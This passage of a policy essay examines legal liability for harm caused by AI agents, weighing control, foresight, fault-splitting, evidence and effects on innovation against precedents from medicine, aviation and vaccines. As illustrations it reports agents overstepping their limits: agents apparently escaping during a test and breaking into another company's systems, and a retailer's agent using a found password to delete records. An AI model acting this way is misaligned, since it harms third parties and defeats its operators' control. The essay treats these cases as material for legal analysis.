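The café owner could have prevented the crash simply by not asking for the test. But the developer could have trained the model to refuse such requests from everyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should be designed to obey the law. In many American states, a person hit by a drunk driver can sue both the driver and the bar that kept serving the driver. *Operational Agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI, that a user's malicious instruction can break the chain of causation back to the developer, but the developer may still share liability for making a tool so easy to exploit.

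Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, puts more weight on the instruction. He compares agents to tools and sees no reason to ask what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that Ferguson also objected in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr on the grounds that other people might misuse its writing tool to produce fake reviews. The comparison fits the café owner fairly well but not the retailer, whose instruction was harmless.

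### Profit and the ability to pay

Another old idea is that a business should bear the losses its activities cause because it takes the profits. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court treated as an expression of the company's business. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

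Profit is a poor basis for deciding which company should answer for an agent's action when both gain from the agent. The retailer saves on wages, and the developer collects a fee. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses a more targeted remedy called unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits that a company made unjustly at someone else's expense. That would do little for Hugging Face, because the break-in didn't improve the test scores.

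Kolt prefers a test based on both who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. American courts usually keep a defendant's wealth out of the jury's decision on fault, with good reason. If wealth alone decided the matter, a rich developer would have to pay for the harm caused by every careless customer. Wealth is more relevant later, in deciding who should bear the loss when one of the parties at fault can't pay.

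| Principle | July attack | Retailer's agent | Café owner's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | OpenAI | Retailer over access, developer over the model | Café owner over the task, developer over refusals |
| Foresight | OpenAI | Both, but the developer knows more about the model | Both |
| Cheapest prevention | OpenAI | Retailer for one business, perhaps the developer for all of them | Café owner for one request, developer for all of them |
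| Profit | OpenAI | Both | Mainly the developer |
| Ability to pay | OpenAI | Usually the developer | Developer |

The principles all lead to the same answer about whom Hugging Face should sue over the July attack, so the dispute there is over what it would have to prove. They conflict most in the café owner's case. She made the reckless choice, but the developer has the money and can prevent thousands of similar requests. In the retailer's case, both companies would be responsible under most of the principles, so the law has to divide the loss between them.

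### Dividing the loss

Suppose a jury finds the retailer 60% at fault for giving the agent too much access, the developer 30% at fault for the model's behaviour, and the supplier 10% at fault for keeping no backups. The supplier's own share reduces its claim from $2 million to $1.8 million. The retailer owes $1.2 million but has only $300,000.

| Rule | Supplier receives | Developer pays | Retailer pays |
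|---|---|---|---|
| Each company is liable for the full claim | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Each company pays only its own share | $900,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| The others divide the unpaid part by fault | $1.575 million | $1.275 million | $300,000 |

The Future of Life Institute's model bill imposes full liability, known in law as joint and several liability. If the retailer has no money, the developer bears the loss under this rule, whereas the supplier bears it under shares by fault. Under the compromise in the last row, used by Connecticut and other states, the developer and the supplier split the unpaid $900,000 three to one, in proportion to their fault.

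American states differ widely in how they divide liability among defendants. California makes each defendant fully liable for economic losses (joint and several liability) but only for its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers when an automated decision breaks the state's discrimination laws. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the law divides fault based on relative responsibility and creates no new joint and several liability.

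A developer that hosts its model can protect itself before anything goes wrong, by requiring customers to carry insurance or by raising its prices. The supplier never chose the retailer's software and had no such opportunity. This makes full liability easier to justify, though it still seems harsh on a developer that was 30% at fault and pays 83% of the claim. Full liability is harder to justify for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it can't require insurance or raise prices.

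Juries usually decide each party's share of the fault, and some jurors may want to blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans two invented accidents each and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% blamed the AI at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

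Many of those participants had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. But in 27% of the answers, the victim or the user received a larger share than proportional scaling would give. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the deployer's from 40% to 30%. The participants worked alone online, so real juries might behave differently after hearing evidence and arguing about it.

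Treating the agent as the deployer's employee would solve this problem, because courts add an employee's fault to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The combined 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for holding one defendant liable for all the damages, so the employer was liable for the full amount.

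Some opponents of full liability worry that jurors who understand the rule will invent a little fault to make a rich company pay. The same experiment found little sign of this. After learning about rules with such thresholds, participants moved a party across a threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 answers from people who had not learned about them.

Contracts can shift the loss among the companies but can't bind the supplier, which didn't sign them. If the retailer has promised to reimburse the developer for any claims and can afford to, the supplier is paid just as it would be without the promise, but the developer recovers all its money and has less reason to retrain the model. A cap on liability can have a similar effect. If the retailer pays the supplier the full $1.8 million, it would normally recover the developer's $600,000 share. If its contract caps the developer's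 liability at one year's fees, it recovers only $60,000.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues would let the developer and deployer divide responsibility through such bargaining, since both are likely to be corporations. That is reasonable for a supermarket chain, but a small shop has to accept the developer's standard terms or do without the agent.

Britain has a simpler arrangement for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also requires a company to accept responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself, and *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends a similar rule for robots. A law for AI agents could name either the developer or the deployer to pay first, so that the victim doesn't have to wait while they argue.

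### Proving the cause

The supplier still has to prove what happened inside systems it doesn't own. Its logs show that someone logged in with an administrator's password from a cloud company's address, but they may not show whether this was a person or an agent, or whose agent it was. Weinstock told Farrar that an agent may also divide its work among thousands of others, which makes the chain of decisions hard to reconstruct.

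Even if the supplier identifies the agent, its action has several possible explanations, each pointing to a different defendant. The model may tend to use any password it finds, the retailer may have told it to finish the job no matter what, or an attacker may have planted instructions in the email. Running the agent again may not settle the question, because the same model can act differently the next time, and the developer may have replaced that model.

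Good records would answer much of this.

| Record | Who can keep it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier attached to the agent's requests | Developer or retailer | Whose agent it was |
| The instruction, and who approved it | Retailer | Whether the user was reckless |
| The passwords and permissions given to the agent | Retailer | Whether the agent exceeded its access |
| The model version and every step it took | Developer | How the agent came to use the password |
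| Safety tests and reports of earlier incidents | Developer | Whether the developer should have expected it |

Kolt discusses identifiers, logs and continuous monitoring, but notes that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. A log of the agent's actions is therefore more reliable evidence than its explanation.

Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Hennis, he added that when companies described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews found that the systems had been carrying out instructions. The July attack doesn't fit that pattern well, because nobody had ordered it.

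Companies may not want to keep such records, because logs cost money, contain confidential data and can help the other side in court. American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not one that never recorded it. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an agent that manages stock would probably not count as high-risk.

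Courts could deal with missing records by shifting the burden of proof. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what they had done. Under a similar rule, the retailer would have to account for the agent's instructions and access, and the developer for the model's behaviour. If either failed to produce a record it could reasonably have kept, the court would presume that its part of the system was to blame.

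The burden of proof should depend on what each party could record. *Operational Agency* argues that if a developer's design hides the work of subagents from the user, the user's failure to step in can't excuse the developer. Companies must also be able to rebut any presumption against them, or a careful developer could have to pay for a fault in a supplier's software.

This would help the supplier most. OpenAI has already admitted that the July agents were its own. In the café owner's case, one saved conversation would prove both that she made the request and that the model failed to refuse it.

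Strict liability would make some of these records unnecessary. Stanciuc reports that the CLAIM Act draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The supplier then wouldn't need the developer's safety tests, but it would still have to show whose agent deleted its records.

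## Does liability slow innovation?

A developer that had to pay for harm even when it had been careful might decide not to build some systems. Opponents of new liability laws fear that this would hold back American AI. The magazine Reason argues that bills like the AI LEAD Act would use up time and money that could keep the country in the lead. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the country must keep innovating so that it doesn't "fall behind China", Roll Call reports.

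The fear that liability slows innovation combines three claims that need different evidence. Liability might reduce invention overall, shift companies' work from new abilities toward safety, or move the work to companies that are harder to sue, including foreign ones. For example, if a law led a developer to delay a new agent and spend the money on containment, a count of new agents would show a slowdown even though the law was having the effect its supporters wanted.

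### Evidence from manufacturing and medicine

Much of the best evidence comes from American medicine, where lawsuits are common and companies leave a public record of their patents and new products. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo carried out the four medical studies in the table.

| Setting | What changed | What happened to innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturers, 1980s | Some companies had higher liability costs than others | At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15% |
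| Medical instruments, 1985–2005 | Some states capped the damages that patients could win | Patents fell by about 14% |
| Radiation scanners, after 2009 | News of overdoses frightened patients and hospitals | Patents on radiation safety more than doubled |
| Medical implants, 1985–1995 | Patients sued the suppliers of raw materials | Patents fell by 36% |
| Medical devices, 1995–2020 | Patients sued the manufacturers | Defendants became about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices of the same kind |

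The figure for manufacturers comes from Viscusi and Moore (1993), *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*. They found that liability encouraged new products when liability costs were low or moderate but discouraged them when those costs were very high. The extra research went mainly into products rather than manufacturing methods, which fits the idea that companies were trying to make their products safer. But the data covered only a few years, so the results may instead reflect that inventive companies had both larger research budgets and more lawsuits.

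The malpractice study has a stronger design. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared states that capped awards for pain and suffering with states that didn't. Inventors patented fewer medical instruments after caps were introduced, probably because doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely, and a cap shrinks the market for it. The fall took about five years to appear and was largest in fields where patients sue most, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Caps didn't significantly affect the most valuable patents, so the study is better evidence about routine improvements than about breakthroughs.

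In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that wrong scanner settings had exposed more than 200 patients to up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on radiation safety with patents on other features of the same machines and found that invention shifted toward safety. Companies added alerts that warned of an overdose, and some revived an old method of building images that needed much less radiation but was slower and produced poorer images. Liability law hadn't changed, and the pressure came from hospitals that wanted to protect their patients.

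The implant study is the best evidence that liability can reduce invention. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Because suppliers earned little from implants, many stopped selling to implant makers, including those whose products had drawn no complaints.

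Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices. American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This is some evidence that liability moves invention abroad. DuPont's research on polymers didn't suffer. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo valued the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but didn't subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

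The damage to innovation seems narrower when patients sue the manufacturer itself. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies. The companies introduced fewer devices of the kinds they were sued over, but only while the lawsuits lasted, about seven years on average. They introduced as many devices of other kinds as before and kept patenting. Devices that came out during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

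Rules of evidence may cause part of the slowdown. Lawyers caution companies about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a redesign can look like an admission that the old version was defective. An AI developer could hesitate to fix a model for the same reason. Federal courts already limit the use of later repairs as evidence of a defect, but state rules vary, so a liability statute could usefully bar that use of a developer's fixes.

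### Small aircraft before and after 1994

Small-aircraft manufacturing is a standard example of an industry that lawsuits nearly destroyed. According to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but 928 in 1994. The industry's yearly liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The three main manufacturers, Beech, Cessna and Piper, said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built.

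Small planes can fly for many decades, and a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever built. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez 2005) reports that Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 but went on spending almost $25 million a year on lawsuits, about as much as it had once spent each year on research. At least one of those lawsuits was over a 47-year-old plane. Beech studied 203 crashes and found none that investigators had blamed on a defect, yet it spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. The companies supplied these figures while asking Congress for protection, but the amounts are large enough to matter even if somewhat exaggerated.

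In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna and Piper soon returned to the market, new companies entered it, and manufacturers spent more on research. Plane shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. Experts GAO consulted thought the law was the main reason, but also credited the strong economy and a new type of shared ownership.

Recessions, Congress's repeal of a tax credit for buyers, and a glut of cheap used planes probably also contributed to the slump. Falling sales also raised the liability cost per plane, because manufacturers had to recover the cost of lawsuits over old planes from fewer and fewer buyers of new ones. If they had still sold 18,000 planes in 1986, the $210 million in liability costs would have come to less than $12,000 per plane.

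The industry also didn't return to its old size. According to AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025*, manufacturers delivered 3,230 planes in 2025. That is less than a fifth of GAO's total for 1978, though the two counts aren't exactly comparable. Prices rose by another 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. The 1994 law seems to have helped the damaged industry survive, but it doesn't seem to have removed most of the causes of its decline.

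Liability may also have made flying more dangerous. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimated that the high price of new planes kept older ones in use and so raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots built their own planes from kits, and these crashed more often. This is the clearest case here of liability moving an activity to people who are harder to sue. The same could happen with AI if a business put off by the price of a well-insured agent ran an open-weight model that no developer takes responsibility for.

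Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied what happened when a plane turned 18 and its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer. The plane's design stayed the same, so any change had to come from the owner or pilot. They flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's description of the published version in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

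### Childhood vaccines and the no-fault fund

In the early 1980s, many American parents came to believe that the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, could cause brain damage. The vaccine could cause fever, which sometimes brought on seizures. HHS's *Why is there a National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that people wrongly concluded from these seizures that the vaccine caused a range of neurological problems.

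Parents filed nine lawsuits against manufacturers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to a Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and there were shortages. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a lower figure for 1984, when parents claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales. In 1986 Lederle raised its price to $11.40 a dose and set aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

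Claims this large are well into the range where Viscusi and Moore found that liability discourages innovation. Viscusi points out in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that, in theory, damages give a company the right incentive when they equal the harm its product does. But these manufacturers faced huge claims for harm that their product mostly hadn't done and that no redesign could have prevented.

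Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, which pays for injuries without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. A family files a claim with a federal court, which must decide it by a deadline. If the child's injury is on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the court normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. The family can reject the court's decision and sue the manufacturer, but the law removes liability for a vaccine's unavoidable side effects. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court read this protection broadly and rejected a claim that a manufacturer should have sold a safer design.

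The fund stabilised the market. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the manufacturer Connaught cut the price of its DTP vaccine by 59% within a few years and said the main reason was the lower risk of lawsuits. Lederle reported spending $48 million on settlements over three years, a large sum but far less than 200 times its annual sales. Uncertainty about jury awards had frightened manufacturers far more than the amounts they eventually paid.

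It is less clear whether the fund led to better vaccines. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold after policies that made vaccines more profitable. But the fund was only one of three policies in the study, as Healthcare Economist explains. The others were a recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B and Medicare's decision to pay for flu vaccines. An earlier version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, found no increase in patents or early research, so companies seem to have finished vaccines they already knew how to make. A gentler whooping cough vaccine, used in Japan since 1981, didn't reach American infants until 1996.

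A fund for AI would be harder to run than one for vaccines. Officials can count vaccine doses and list the injuries that doctors recognise, and the government tests each vaccine's safety before it goes on sale. No comparable list exists of the harm an agent might do. A flat tax would also charge careful and careless developers at the same rate, so safety would depend almost entirely on regulation. The government had a special reason to protect vaccine makers, because vaccinating children also protects other people, whereas an agent that breaks into computers harms them. A fund makes more sense for victims who can't find out whose agent caused the damage, since they have no one to sue.

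### Do lawsuits add anything to markets and regulation?

Steven Shavell, whose theory supports strict liability in some cases, is sceptical about it for many ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), he and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that companies selling widely used products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators can ban them. Insurance pays many of the victims' costs. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that the legal system uses up about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. They also noted that research on small aircraft, cars and the DTP vaccine hadn't shown that liability reduced accidents.

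John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky answered the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that a few studies of three industries were too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. Regulators miss dangers, and lawyers can uncover them by demanding a company's internal documents. Insurance often doesn't cover all of victims' losses. Goldberg and Zipursky also value an injured person's right to hold the responsible company to account, which the cost comparison leaves out.

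The newer research on medical devices supports Goldberg and Zipursky on safety. The FDA regulates these devices and hospitals choose them carefully, yet manufacturers still made safer ones after patients sued. That doesn't prove the improvement was worth the legal costs, and the two sides would probably disagree about how to value a victim's chance to be heard in court.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is much weaker for harm to strangers. Hugging Face wasn't buying anything from OpenAI in the July test, so it couldn't punish the company by taking its business elsewhere. OpenAI's customers lost nothing in the attack and had little reason to pay more for a model that was less likely to attack someone else. Regulation could make up for the missing market pressure, but California's law didn't even require a report of the attack.

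### What carries over to AI

The effect of liability depends heavily on its size relative to the business. The richest developers could easily afford the $100 million a year in expected damages from the earlier example, so ordinary claims would probably leave them in the range where Viscusi and Moore found more research. The vaccine makers' experience suggests that uncertainty could still frighten these developers, especially if juries could award punitive damages for disasters that hadn't happened.

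Small companies are more exposed to liability, and the implant study suggests that their inability to pay claims could affect other companies too. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw, because harm is hard to predict and many of the businesses using the technology are small enough to go bankrupt. Suppose a start-up uses a frontier model to manage hospital records and can't pay for the damage after an accident. If the law makes the developer pay the whole claim, the developer may stop selling to start-ups that work with hospitals, as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers.

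Developers have more reason to stay in the market than DuPont had, because selling models is their main business. They also have more influence over the result than DuPont had as a polymer supplier, because their training helps determine what an agent does, such as whether it uses a password it happens to find. An exemption as broad as the one Congress gave suppliers in 1998 would therefore protect developers from claims over dangers they could have reduced. Requiring the start-up to carry insurance would deal with the same problem with less harm to safety, if insurers were willing to sell it.

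The evidence on pilots doesn't apply well to AI. A pilot who can't sue has a strong reason to fly carefully, and can do so. A business can improve its security, but it can't control whether someone else's AI agent attacks it.

AI also changes much faster than aircraft. A company that hosts its models can withdraw an old one in a day, so it won't face lawsuits over products it sold 47 years ago. A developer of open-weight models might, since copies keep working as long as anyone runs them. A time limit like the one for aircraft, but much shorter than 18 years, would make that risk easier to price. The faster pace also makes delays worse for developers. A seven-year slowdown in one type of medical device has limited effects, but a slowdown that long in AI would last longer than ChatGPT had existed when OpenAI's agents escaped.

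Companies are usually liable where they sell a product or where it does harm, so foreign competition is a weaker objection to liability than it first appears. Toyota and Volkswagen can't avoid American lawsuits by building cars abroad. A Chinese company that sold agents to American businesses could face the same claims as OpenAI, and OpenAI couldn't escape American victims' claims by moving its laboratory abroad.

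Foreign companies can still have an advantage. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a worker injured by a British company's machine couldn't sue the company in his home state of New Jersey. Even a victim who wins may not be able to collect from a company with no American assets. Congress could reduce this advantage by requiring foreign developers to keep an insured representative in the United States. That would work for companies that sell a service, but not for those that only post a model's weights online.

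### Evidence from the AI laws themselves

There is very little direct evidence that AI laws have slowed innovation, and almost none about liability. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and doesn't make developers compensate anyone. The European Commission's power to fine developers is only a few months old, and Europe's new Product Liability Directive is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

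OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to develop frontier models in San Francisco under SB 53. That counts against the idea that a reporting law would drive developers out of California, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that could cost them billions. The controls that OpenAI added after the July attack were expensive, but that expense is a cost of containment rather than of SB 53.

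Companies have held products back from Europe, mostly for reasons other than the AI Act. In 2024 Meta withheld an AI model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its dispute with regulators was mainly about using Europeans' personal data. Apple delayed its AI features in Europe because of a competition law. Threats to leave are less reliable evidence than delays. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

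Figures for compliance costs are mostly forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of extra work, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs come to about 5% to 9% of the price. The estimate covered systems used in areas such as recruitment, so it doesn't indicate what a frontier developer would spend.

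Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, has been in force since 2018, so researchers can measure more of its effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This is a serious warning about rules that apply to every small developer, but it is much less relevant to SB 53, which covers only a handful of companies. A liability law that covered every firm that retrains a model could have a similar effect to the GDPR's.
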